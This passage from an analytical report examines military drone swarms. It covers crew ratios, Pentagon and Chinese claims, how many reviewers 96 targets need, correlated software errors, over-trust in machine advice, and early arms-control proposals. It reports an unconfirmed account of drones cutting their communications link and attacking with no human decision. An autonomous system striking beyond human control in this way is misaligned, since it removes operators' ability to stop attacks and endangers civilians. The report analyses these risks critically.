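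Lorenz Meier, the head of Auterion, told The Straits Times that the drones communicate so that they can attack targets in order of priority. If one is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Unlike Brimstone, the drones can change their plan during the attack. Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of the small computers that can run Nemyx, and soldiers there may already be using the software, according to the newspaper.

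Only the Pentagon and the vendor witnessed the test, and both want the software to succeed. Their video is good evidence that one operator can direct this kind of attack under test conditions, but it gives no failure rate, and targets on a test range are already known to be legitimate.

Even a small test was a notable step for the American armed forces. According to Breaking Defense (2026), at least one trained operator currently has to direct each of their drones constantly in all but the most basic tasks. The first round of the Drone Dominance programme tested drones individually. Swarm Defense (2026), a manufacturer in the competition, says that only the third and fourth rounds explicitly require operators to control more than one drone.

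Swarm Defense also says its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions. The company grew out of a drone light show business, where it developed the software. Light shows do test whether the software can keep drones apart, but the operators know in advance where each drone should be, and nobody is jamming the radio or hiding from the cameras.

### The Pentagon's control software

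For larger and more varied groups, the Pentagon is paying for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. On 13 January, the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body responsible for autonomous weapons.

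The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into orders for many kinds of vehicle. A commander would state the desired effect, limits, timing and priorities in plain language. One program would interpret the words, and another would divide the work among the vehicles. Breaking Defense says in theory one service member without special training could direct a group of vehicles this way.

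The contest has five phases, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. It starts with software development, moves to real-world tests, and later includes finding targets and eventually attacking them. A company that fails a round drops out. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload.

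Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a document about one of the successful bids. Applied Intuition, a contractor, would supply the interface, Noda AI would supply the software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts. An open-source OpenAI model would translate voice commands into digital instructions. People familiar with the bid said the model would not operate the swarm or have any authority over weapons or targets. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the entire project.

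The Decoder reports that several defence officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translation. This keeps the model from choosing a target, but the fleet still receives the model's version of the order. If a commander tells 30 vehicles to search both sides of a road and stay away from the school, and the software omits the instruction about the school, all 30 receive the same faulty order. The commander can catch the mistake by checking the translation before sending it, but that takes away some of the speed that plain language was supposed to provide.

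On 19 November 2026 the Department of War announced that the programme had advanced. Its statement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), says the software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, such as air and sea. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps manage the Pentagon's uncrewed systems, said the software "places the operator at the center". The statement doesn't give the number of vehicles, their performance or the operators' workload. The department promised to publish the results when the contest ends. The contest was supposed to last six months, but ten had passed by the time of the announcement.

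Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, had set a stricter standard in January, saying that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. The published results would have to measure that understanding to show that the software meets this standard, since an operator can find a system easy to use and still misunderstand it.

### China's 96 and 200

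The two largest recent figures come from Chinese state television. One, from the March 2026 broadcast, is a limit of 96 drones for a single Atlas operator. The drones fly in formation and share tasks. A full group needs two launch vehicles and a command vehicle.

Earlier in 2026, in a report on research at the National University of Defense Technology, state television had also said that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to the broadcast, the drones use onboard software to communicate and divide up their work, so the soldier doesn't fly them individually. The university had shown its mosquito-sized drone on the same broadcaster the year before.

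Both claims are technically plausible as far as flying is concerned. The American tests had reached 50 and 103 drones a decade earlier, and commercial light shows use far more. But a maximum is different from a count of drones in the air, and neither broadcast included the data an outsider would need to check it, such as losses, the operator's error rate or the effect of jamming. China also has a reason to impress Taiwan and the United States. The figures may still be true, but they describe what a system can reach under conditions its owner chose, and nobody has reported its use in a war.

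### How many people each drone takes

The "one operator" of a swarm rarely works alone. The Ukrainian officer who used Swarmer said its missions involved a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. Without the software, the same work would require nine people. The table compares these crews with The Straits Times' upper figure of six people for one small drone.

| Arrangement | People | Drones | People per drone |
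|---|---|---|---|
| One small drone, upper figure | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Three drones without Swarmer | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Three drones with Swarmer | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Eight drones with Swarmer, if the crew stays at three | 3 | 8 | About 0.4 |

The usual Swarmer mission therefore still takes one person per drone, which is a large saving but far from one person for dozens of drones. The last row assumes a crew size for the eight-drone missions, since the officer didn't give one.

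The first row also counts maintenance, which the others may leave out. Suppose each drone needs one more person to load it and change its battery, with or without the software. The software then cuts the three-drone crew from 12 people to six, a reduction of half rather than the two thirds implied by the officer's figures. The broadcast ratio for Atlas also leaves out support crew. If its launch, command and support vehicles each need two people, a group with two launch vehicles needs eight people, or one for every 12 drones. To get close to the broadcast ratio, an army would have to automate loading and repair as well as flying.

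### The dispute among Ukrainian developers

At a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv in May 2026, Ukrainian officers and developers disagreed about how much swarms matter. Supporters expect a few operators to control dozens or even hundreds of attack drones at once, overwhelming Russian defences and offsetting Russia's larger army. Lebedenko thought massive deployment was possible in the coming years and said the main goal was to save soldiers' lives. An officer of the 412th Brigade with the call sign Colt said the only question was when the technology would be ready. Kupriienko had already told Defense One that Swarmer wanted to expand its groups to hundreds of drones.

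Yaroslav Azhniuk, head of The Fourth Law, called swarms "completely overrated" and said they got attention because they make a good science-fiction story. He compared them to a single feature of Microsoft Word that people mistake for the whole product. In his view the larger goal is "massively scalable autonomy", meaning huge numbers of drones that can each fly and find targets without a pilot.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since Swarmer licenses software for groups of drones and The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for individual ones. Their disagreement is still substantive, because it concerns what coordination adds once each drone can complete an attack alone.

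Suppose ten autonomous drones arrive over ten equally attractive targets, and each hits whatever it attacks. If each picks a target at random, some will pick the same one, and together they will hit an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5. They would hit all ten, over half as many again, if they coordinated to divide up the targets. But an army could instead send 22 uncoordinated drones, which would hit about nine targets on average. At $448 each, the 12 extra drones cost about $5,400. If the targets are armoured vehicles, that is a small price for avoiding a complicated radio network that an enemy can jam.

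Azhniuk has a good case where drones are plentiful and the targets are worth much more than the drones. Supporters of swarms have a better one where drones are scarce or timing matters, as when several must arrive together to get past a defence. Present systems also favour swarms in one respect, because coordination can already save some of the operator's time, while dependable autonomous target-finding remains a goal. Most Ukrainian FPV drones still need a person to find the target.

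Azhniuk's scepticism about swarms does not imply support for closer human supervision. In Fink's description of Swarmer's system, the operator still chooses the targets. The Fourth Law, by contrast, lists target detection and identification among the challenges it wants to solve next, and a drone that can do both could complete a mission with very little human involvement. Azhniuk justified this goal by comparing it to the race for the atomic bomb and asking what would happen if Russia achieved complete autonomy first. Thomas Adams made much the same argument about competition in 2001.

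### Numbers displayed and numbers used in combat

The table separates reported combat use, live tests, and claims on state television. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* describes another test, in which the Israeli company Aeronautics says one operator controlled several drones.

| Case | Drones | Operators | Coordination | Who chose the targets | Who vouches for it |
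|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combat use** | | | | | |
| Gaza, 2021 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear | Unclear; drones searched for rocket crews | Israeli military and press |
| Swarmer, from 2024 | Usually 3, up to 8 | 1, in a crew of 3 | Drones share data and divide tasks | Operator sets a target or a search zone | Company and a Ukrainian officer |
| Pasika | Not disclosed | 1 | Radio links while circling | Operator | Company and a National Guard operator |
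| V2U | Unclear | Unclear | Coloured wings and cameras | The drone, according to Ukraine | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| Lasar's Group, 2026 | 5 | 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Mukhina |
| Cargo flights, 2026 | Not disclosed | 1 | Software plans all routes | No targets | Ukrainian defence ministry |
| **Live tests** | | | | | |
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | 1 | Radio; some drones follow others | No targets | The researchers |
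| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Ground team, size unclear | Drones decide together | People set objectives; no attacks | Pentagon |
| Swarm Forge, 2026 | Several, reportedly 3 | 1 | Radio; shared priority list | Operator | Pentagon and Auterion |
| Aeronautics, 2026 | Several | 1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | The manufacturer |
| Pentagon control software, 2026 | Not published | 1 | Software divides the work | Not published | Pentagon |
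| **Broadcast claims** | | | | | |
| Atlas, 2026 | Up to 96 | 1 | Formation and shared tasks | Software, in the demonstration | Chinese state television |
| Chinese university research, 2026 | More than 200 | 1 | Drones divide tasks | Not disclosed | Chinese state television |

The 96 drones claimed for Atlas are 32 times Swarmer's usual combat group and 12 times its largest, and the 200-drone claim is 25 times its largest. Part of this gap comes from comparing a maximum with everyday use. Swarmer's own numbers also drop between plans and combat. It plans groups of more than 100 drones and has tested 25, but it has used at most eight in combat and typically uses three.

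The figures also describe different tasks. In the United States the number fell from 103 unarmed drones in 2016 to a handful of armed ones in 2026, because armed drones have to carry explosives and hit particular targets safely, which formation flying does not require. Even in DARPA's exercise at Fort Campbell, a single person commanded more than 100 vehicles only if simulated ones are counted.

Combat groups may be larger than the public record suggests, because armies hide their best methods. Tsvok said in May 2026 that there was much Ukraine could not yet reveal. But Swarmer and the Ukrainian government have eagerly publicised successes, and neither has announced a combat group of dozens under one operator.

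Far larger numbers of drones do attack at once. On 13 March 2026 Russian military commentators said Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front had reached 20 kilometres deep and allowed a rapid advance. The Straits Times said swarms may have played a role. But the number of drones doesn't show how many each person controlled, since a hundred ordinary crews with three or four drones each could have produced the same total. Commentators on the losing side also have a reason to exaggerate it.

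Russia's long-range raids are even larger. Ukraine Crisis Media Center reports that Russia launched 502 Shahed and decoy drones in one night in September 2025. Ukraine stopped 430 of them, and 69 hit targets in 14 places. Most drones of this type follow routes that their crews enter before launch, so hundreds can fly at once without individual pilots or coordination in the air. In the fighting so far, attacks by hundreds of drones have mostly relied on numbers rather than coordination, and the groups shown to coordinate have had ten drones or fewer.

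## What a person can still control when many weapons attack at once

In the best-documented Ukrainian groups, one operator commands at most eight drones and can look at every target. That becomes much harder with 96 drones, the limit Chinese state television gives for China's Atlas system. Suppose 96 drones search an area and each proposes one target within the same five minutes. Somebody has to look at each drone's picture and accept or refuse the target before that drone attacks.

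### How long it takes to check 96 targets

At 30 seconds per check, one reviewer would need 48 minutes. A reviewer can finish only 10 checks in five minutes, so the attack needs 10 reviewers. At 10 seconds per check, one reviewer would need 16 minutes, and four could finish within five. Ten seconds may be long enough to recognise a tank, but it leaves little time to look for people standing near it.

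These numbers apply when proposals arrive evenly and no reviewer pauses. If each check takes 30 seconds, the 10 reviewers would be busy 96 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent at which performance suffered in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cited. The table's last column covers a worse case, in which all 96 proposals arrive at once and each target disappears from view within a minute.

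| Time per check | Total review time | Reviewers needed | Reviewers busy no more than 70% of the time | Reviewers if all arrive at once and 60 seconds are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 16 minutes | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 20 seconds | 32 minutes | 7 | 10 | 32 |
| 30 seconds | 48 minutes | 10 | 14 | 48 |
| 60 seconds | 96 minutes | 20 | 28 | 96 |

A much larger number of targets can be easier to check if they are spread out over time. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera video, and people still validate the targets. At 30 seconds each, 12,000 checks take 100 hours, so one post staffed around the clock could handle them. The 96 drones produce proposals 16 times as fast, but only for five minutes. An army would have to keep 10 or more trained reviewers ready for a burst of work that might come once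 a day.

### Why mistakes come together

Suppose the software gets 2 percent of its identifications wrong, and each mistake is independent of the others. Without human checks, an attack involving 96 identifications would have an average of 96 × 0.02, or about two, mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake would be 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or about 86 percent.

The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because all 96 drones run the same software over the same ground. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automation for safety-critical work, gives the example of a vision system that learned from summer images and behaves differently once the leaves change colour. If that happens to one drone over an autumn forest, it can happen to all of them. The paper also reports that when engineers consider simultaneous failures in the digital controls of nuclear plants, they worry mainly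 about software faults common to every identical copy.

Suppose instead that one attack in 20 takes place in conditions that confuse the software, and it gets 30 percent of its identifications wrong. In the other 19 attacks it gets about half a percent wrong. The overall error rate is still 2 percent.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per attack | 1.9 | 1.9 |
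| Chance of at least one | 86% | 43% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 40,000 | About 1 in 20 |

When the weapons all make the same mistakes, most attacks go better than average and a few go terribly. An army could easily miss the problem in testing, because there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 trial attacks will meet the conditions that cause those mistakes.

The way a group combines its readings can spread mistakes further. Burak Oktenli, a specialist in the governance of autonomous systems, describes several arrangements in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). In one, a lead drone coordinates the attack, and its followers repeat any error it makes. In another, a small group attacks only if every member's own threshold is met. As with the sensors in Libicki's Mesh, this helps only if the machines err independently. Three drones that are each wrong 2 percent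 of the time will then all wrongly agree only eight times in a million, but if they share a flaw, they may all wrongly agree nearly 2 percent of the time.

The best remedy is a second check that works differently, such as a heat sensor or software that another team trained on other data. The same model's estimate of its own confidence doesn't help much because, as Grosvenor and colleagues point out, it has the same blind spots. A different check adds cost and weight to a drone that sells for about $450. It also means missing more real targets, since two independent systems that each recognise 90 percent of them will both recognise only 81 percent.

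A person can find shared mistakes with a spot check. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each target can examine 10 of the 96 in five minutes. If 29 of the 96 are wrong, a random sample of 10 will include at least one of them 98 percent of the time, and the reviewer can halt the whole attack. If only two are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them only 20 percent of the time. A spot check is therefore a good way to prevent an attack on many wrong targets, provided the reviewer recognises the mistake, but it gives little protection to the people in a single wrongly identified vehicle.

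### Three forms of control

A person can approve every target, approve targets in groups, or set limits before launch and let the drones attack within them.

| | What the person knows | What the person can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each target | What each target looked like a moment ago | Any single attack | Too slowly, or too hastily |
| Approving a group | Where the group is and roughly what is in it | The whole group, and single targets if the display allows it | One wrong target hides among correct ones |
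| Setting limits in advance | The area, the plan and the software's test record | The launch, and later attacks while the radio works | Conditions change, or the software misreads a target inside the limits |

When a person approves each target, the drone sends a picture and a label, the reviewer compares them, and the software releases that one drone. This gives the closest control, but only if the reviewer checks carefully. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, argues that oversight can fail even with a person in place if they have to work too fast, can't see the underlying data or belong to an organisation that rewards speed. It cites 2024 reports that officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving a targeting system's output, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

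*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that early reports were probably wrong to claim that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected combatants, had only seconds to decide. It also says that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders would accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any officer looked at a name. A commander who accepts targets at 90 percent confidence, with no further checks, should expect about 10 wrong ones among 96, even if the software's confidence estimates are perfectly accurate.

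To let one person approve targets in groups, the software might sort the 96 targets into eight groups of 12, such as vehicles in a column, and show each group on a map with a list. At 30 seconds per group, the person finishes in four minutes, which is 2.5 seconds per target. If the software wrongly identifies 2 percent of targets, and its mistakes are independent, each group has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for a fighter pilot who supervises drones. If the drone's software quickly offers a list of targets, the pilot may overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. A reviewer who notices a mistake may still hesitate to refuse the group, because that means giving up 11 good targets. The display can let the reviewer cross out single entries, but then somebody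 has to go back to examining each one.

The definition of a group also matters. The Pentagon describes the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon as a discrete group of potential targets. Just Security finds the Pentagon's interpretation of this unclear, and suggests that the term could in theory cover a formation that the drone's own software identifies. An ambulance that joins a column later is safe from a system that works correctly if the operator approved attacks on 12 particular vehicles that the software keeps tracking, but it may not be if the approval covers any vehicle in a column of that kind.

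Setting limits in advance takes the least time during the attack. The commander draws an area, sets a start and an end time, lists the permitted types of target and caps the number of attacks. Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A drone can enforce the time limit with a clock, and the area limit with a position estimate, as long as nobody is faking its satellite signals. The limit on target type doesn't protect against recognition errors, because it depends on the same image recognition software that makes them. If the software labels a tractor as a tank, a "tanks only" rule allows the attack.

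The cap on numbers limits the damage from a shared fault. If 30 percent of identifications are wrong, a cap of 20 attacks reduces the expected number of mistaken attacks from 29 to 6, but it also lets up to 76 real targets escape. Drones also need radio contact to keep a common count. Without it, the commander has to choose 20 drones before takeoff and let only those attack.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defends this kind of delegation, arguing that "control" conflicts with autonomy even among people and that commanders should treat machines more like subordinate commanders, who are free to act within their orders. The comparison describes the workload well, but a subordinate officer understands why an order was given, can see that the situation has changed, and can go to prison for ignoring it. A drone can check only the conditions it was programmed to check, so its orders need much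 tighter limits than an officer's.

An army can combine these methods, for example by setting limits for the whole attack, checking a sample, and requiring individual approval near houses. Oktenli argues that engineers and commanders fix the point of human decision while designing the system, and that nobody can add one after a strike. He wants the legal review of a new weapon to identify where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation.

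### When the radio link fails

Suppose jamming begins halfway through the five minutes, when reviewers have approved 48 of the 96 targets. If every drone aborts when it loses contact, the enemy can save all 96 targets with a jammer. If the drones continue only against approved targets, 48 attacks go ahead and nobody can call them off. If all of them continue, half the attacks hit something that no person has looked at.

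Under the 2012 wording of the US Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact must not select and attack any target that an authorised person had not already selected. The rule sets no limit on how old that selection may be. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2023 directive still lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

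Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that 10 Ukrainian drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and struck them with no human input in the final decision. The government has not confirmed the claim, and officially Ukraine doesn't field drones that can do this. If the account is accurate, nobody could have stopped the attack once the link was cut, and people could have controlled the choice of targets only through limits set beforehand.

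A better arrangement is an authorisation that expires. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of two aircraft and a ground vehicle defending a coast against an intruding drone. The software starts a mission only if a supervisor has authorised a response to that particular threat and both the authorisation and the evidence are still current. An authorisation expires after 15 seconds, and the confirmation of a threat expires after 10. In all 60 runs with conflicting, badly timed or unauthorised evidence, the software correctly started no mission.

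The simulation also revealed a timing weakness. The software dated a threat from the moment it was confirmed, so evidence that was already two seconds old stayed valid for another full 10 seconds. Borghoff and colleagues know how to fix this but didn't, because the fix would have changed all their measurements. In a real system such delays could add up, and an enemy who can tamper with the clocks could keep an old approval valid.

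Approvals that expire also give the supervisor more work. An FPV drone needs about 45 seconds to fly its last kilometre, so the supervisor would have to renew a 15-second approval twice. For 96 drones, that makes 288 decisions instead of 96. A 45-second approval avoids the renewals, but a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel more than 600 metres in that time. With either approval length, jamming that outlasts the approval stops the attack.

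### Group behaviour that testing can miss

Even with a perfect radio link, a group of drones can behave in ways that nobody would expect from the rules each drone follows. Suppose that each drone searches near any target that another drone has just attacked, because enemy vehicles often travel together. The rule is sensible, but it means that one mistaken attack may lead to others. If each attack leads to an average of 0.5 further attacks, a single mistake results in an average of two attacks in total. If each leads to 0.9, the total is 10. Above 1, the chain can continue until the drones run out. A small change in how far the drones search could move the average from below 1 to above it.

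In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) draws on complexity research to argue that unpredictability is a basic property of swarms, which makes them both adaptable and risky. Surprises can come from the drones' effects on one another, an operator's intervention, or surroundings that the designers did not expect. Even in a computer simulation, the same scenario can end very differently if the drones start in a slightly different state.

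Testing every case is impossible for all but the smallest groups. If each of 10 drones can be searching, attacking, damaged or out of contact, the group has more than a million possible combinations, not counting differences in terrain, weather or the enemy's actions. Testers can sample the cases, but detecting rare failures takes very large samples. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one mission in 1,000 ends in a serious failure, an army would need about 3,000 test missions without one. With 96 one-way drones per mission at $448 each, the tests would use about $129 million worth of drones. The enemy would meanwhile change its vehicles, decoys and jamming, so some of the results would soon be out of date.

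Simulation is far cheaper and can uncover design mistakes. Borghoff and colleagues gave each vehicle a safety monitor that could veto dangerous movements, but initially relied on the vehicle's steering software to carry out the veto. When they simulated an attacker taking over that software, the software did not apply the veto, and no collisions were prevented. They then placed an independent gate between the steering software and the autopilot, and it prevented every collision in those tests. The gate works because it checks simple things, such as distance to an obstacle, tilt and battery charge, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle below is a tank or an ambulance.

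Hälterlein concludes that neither a supervisor who can intervene nor rules set in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks by an autonomous swarm. That is true, but some rules hold however the swarm behaves. If no drone can cross a certain line, the swarm cannot cross it either. Rules for the whole swarm, such as a cap on total attacks, are less reliable because each drone detects only part of what is happening. Designers can reduce the risk by relying as much as possible on limits that each drone can enforce on its own.

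Hälterlein also warns that too much interference can remove the adaptability that makes a swarm useful, or cause the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Drones that all stop at the same boundary, for example, may crowd together and collide. The groups recorded in combat so far are small, so this is mainly a reason to be cautious about making them larger.

### Trusting the machine too much

Even with enough time, a person may approve a bad target because the software recommends it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested this with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer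 before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

The robot had warned that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The 41 percent looks slightly too low, because reversing 67 percent of answers at random would leave about 45 percent correct, but following the robot clearly made people less accurate.

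Kahn and colleagues found much less over-trust among future officers. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following it, compared with 18 percent for the public.

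The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of trials, that seems to include people who had agreed with the advice from the start.

The two studies also differ in how well participants could check the machine's advice. In the easier rounds, the cadets and the public could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory of the symbol. People therefore seem to rely on a machine most when they can't check it, which is a good reason to send a drone's reviewer a clear picture as well as a label. Neither study involved experienced soldiers in combat, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military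 procedure.

Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the software gets 2 percent of targets wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of those mistakes. Then 0.4 percent of all targets are mistakes that get through. If the software improves and gets only 0.5 percent wrong, but reviewers relax and catch only 20 percent of the mistakes, the share that gets through is still 0.4 percent of all targets.

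Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced over-trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, though nobody has shown that they work for a soldier with 96 targets to check. They also take time. If forming an independent judgement lengthens each check from 10 to 30 seconds, the attack needs 10 reviewers instead of four. Training may help too, though Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that it explains the cadets' better results.

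The layout of the screen can also turn a real decision into a formality. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) studied the ethics of drone swarms for a Dutch research project with military and rescue uses. He describes how a principle such as human oversight becomes a procedure and then a prompt on a screen. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to object. According to research he cites, effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. One person reviewing all 96 proposals alone would have three seconds for each. That person could refuse a proposal but would have hardly any of the information needed to judge it, and may still take the blame if something goes wrong.

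Longo recommends displays that show conflicting data and doubtful areas instead of a single colour or score, and records of what the operator knew at the time. Both make each check slower. Oktenli points out that a tamper-proof log can show when the sensors agreed and what probability the software assigned to each identification, but not whether the sensors were right. An enemy who gradually distorts the sensors' picture over several weeks can leave an orderly log, so investigators also need independent evidence of what was on the ground.

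### Defenders who cannot wait

A defender can't choose when an attack arrives. Suppose the 96 drones fly at 80 kilometres an hour towards a base that can hit them from two kilometres away. Each is in range for 90 seconds. If they arrive together and a person needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, that person can approve nine shots. The base would need 11 people to approve one shot at each drone. If only half the shots hit, it would need about 22, because each drone would take two shots on average.

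American policy has long made an exception for this situation. The 2012 directive let supervised autonomous weapons defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they did not select people as targets. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version also waives senior review for systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. This widens the exception considerably, because an armed robot, unlike a base, can drive into enemy territory and then defend itself automatically there.

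Automatic defence against drones is easier to justify than automatic attack, because a wrong shot usually destroys a machine with nobody aboard. The serious danger is to crewed aircraft, and requiring a person's approval doesn't always protect them. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

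The crew of a base can leave the automatic defence off until it expects an attack, as a ship's crew can with its close-in guns. It can also limit the defence to small, slow objects in one part of the sky. These limits exclude airliners, however the recognition software classifies them. They also exclude fast missiles, which need a separate defence. The defender's own drones are small and slow too, so they need either an identification signal, which an enemy may copy or jam, or a safe corridor, which an enemy may discover and use.

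Adding cameras may be a better way to save time than removing the person. In Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, the camera had the narrowest coverage of the four kinds of sensor, and the software could not confirm a threat until the camera had seen it. If a real base has the same problem, more cameras would give its crew earlier warning and more time to decide. Attackers can respond with cheap decoys that force the crew to leave the automatic defence on all night, and the base may have to keep its own drones on the ground while it is on.

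## Proposals to limit small armed machines and swarms, 2006 to 2026

An army that limits its drones to one area, or its automatic guns to small and slow targets, can drop the limit whenever the fighting gets worse. An arms-control agreement is harder to drop, because other countries have accepted the same limit and may be able to check compliance. The first detailed proposal to limit very small military machines set a minimum size and did not try to define human control.

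### Altmann's size limit

In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a ban on almost all mobile machines below a size limit somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 metres. The ban would cover land, water and air, apply to civilians as well as armed forces, and start at the development stage. It would include armed and unarmed machines, whatever their degree of autonomy, and insects with electronic implants.

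Altmann wanted such a broad ban because small machines are easy to hide, armies could use them in very large numbers, and terrorists might get hold of them. He thought armed forces would lose little, since larger craft have more speed, range and payload. Armed forces would not have to scrap anything either, because the crewless weapons then in service were all more than a metre long.

An earlier report on the same research, Altmann's *Nanotechnology and preventive arms control* (2005), also recommended a ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres. That would have outlawed the penny-sized sensors of Libicki's Mesh. The worry, according to a 2006 review in Forum on Physics & Society, was that undetectable sensors might improve targeting so much that the victim of an attack could no longer strike back, which would tempt both sides to strike first.

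Altmann's proposal made exceptions for exploring other planets, searching collapsed or dangerous buildings, inspecting narrow pipes, and surgery. Armed forces could use only the exception for surgery. Each exception would carry restrictions, such as a licence, a cap on numbers, a maximum range of 100 metres or a mandatory power cable. Rescue teams could have limited numbers of robots 5 to 20 centimetres long, which might have covered the cockroaches that searched the rubble in Myanmar. Toy robots would have to be at least 20 centimetres long, and Altmann did not expect the toy industry to object much. Shops now sell toy quadcopters that fit in a palm, so the same rule would meet far more resistance today.

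A size limit is attractive because inspectors can check it with a tape measure, without reading any software. Altmann proposed visits to bases, training grounds and laboratories, and wanted inspectors to carry microscopes from the start. Because most of the exceptions were civilian, inspectors would also need access to factories, police premises and biology laboratories. But small machines are much harder to find than to measure, since a thousand palm-sized drones fit in a van.

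The choice between a minimum size of 0.2 and 0.5 metres matters more now than it seemed to in 2006, because most FPV drones fall between the two. A 0.5-metre minimum would ban one of the most widely used weapons in Ukraine, while a 0.2-metre minimum would allow nearly all FPV drones.

Altmann and Suter (2023) returned to the idea of size limits in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*. Their 2021 list of 152 types of small uncrewed aircraft included 24 armed ones, none under 20 centimetres. A minimum size of 20 centimetres would be the easiest limit to agree on, because armies would give up almost nothing they use. By 2023 they ranked size limits fourth among five options, behind limits on autonomy and on swarms, and thought any negotiation unlikely given the international situation at the time.

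### "Slaughterbots" and the argument about scale

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, released "Slaughterbots", an eight-minute film in which all the drones are computer-generated. A fictional executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies to the person and kills them. He tells the audience that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and students.

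The idea for the film came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell told Crowder (2017) that it was meant to show how autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". He argued that someone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who were still better than software, but could not find enough pilots for tens of thousands. Once software makes the decision to kill, killing more people requires only more hardware, just as Google can serve a billion users without a billion employees.

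Russell therefore worried less about robot tanks, which stay expensive, than about cheaper weapons. In 2019, Breaking Defense reported, he compared the price of an American tank, around $9 million, with far cheaper ways to kill a city's inhabitants. The price of one tank would now buy about 20,000 of the guided Ukrainian drones that cost $448 each.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to Crowder's *Don’t fear the robopocalypse* (2018), published a rebuttal within weeks. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives its opening, which calls the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions that Scharre rejected:

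- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
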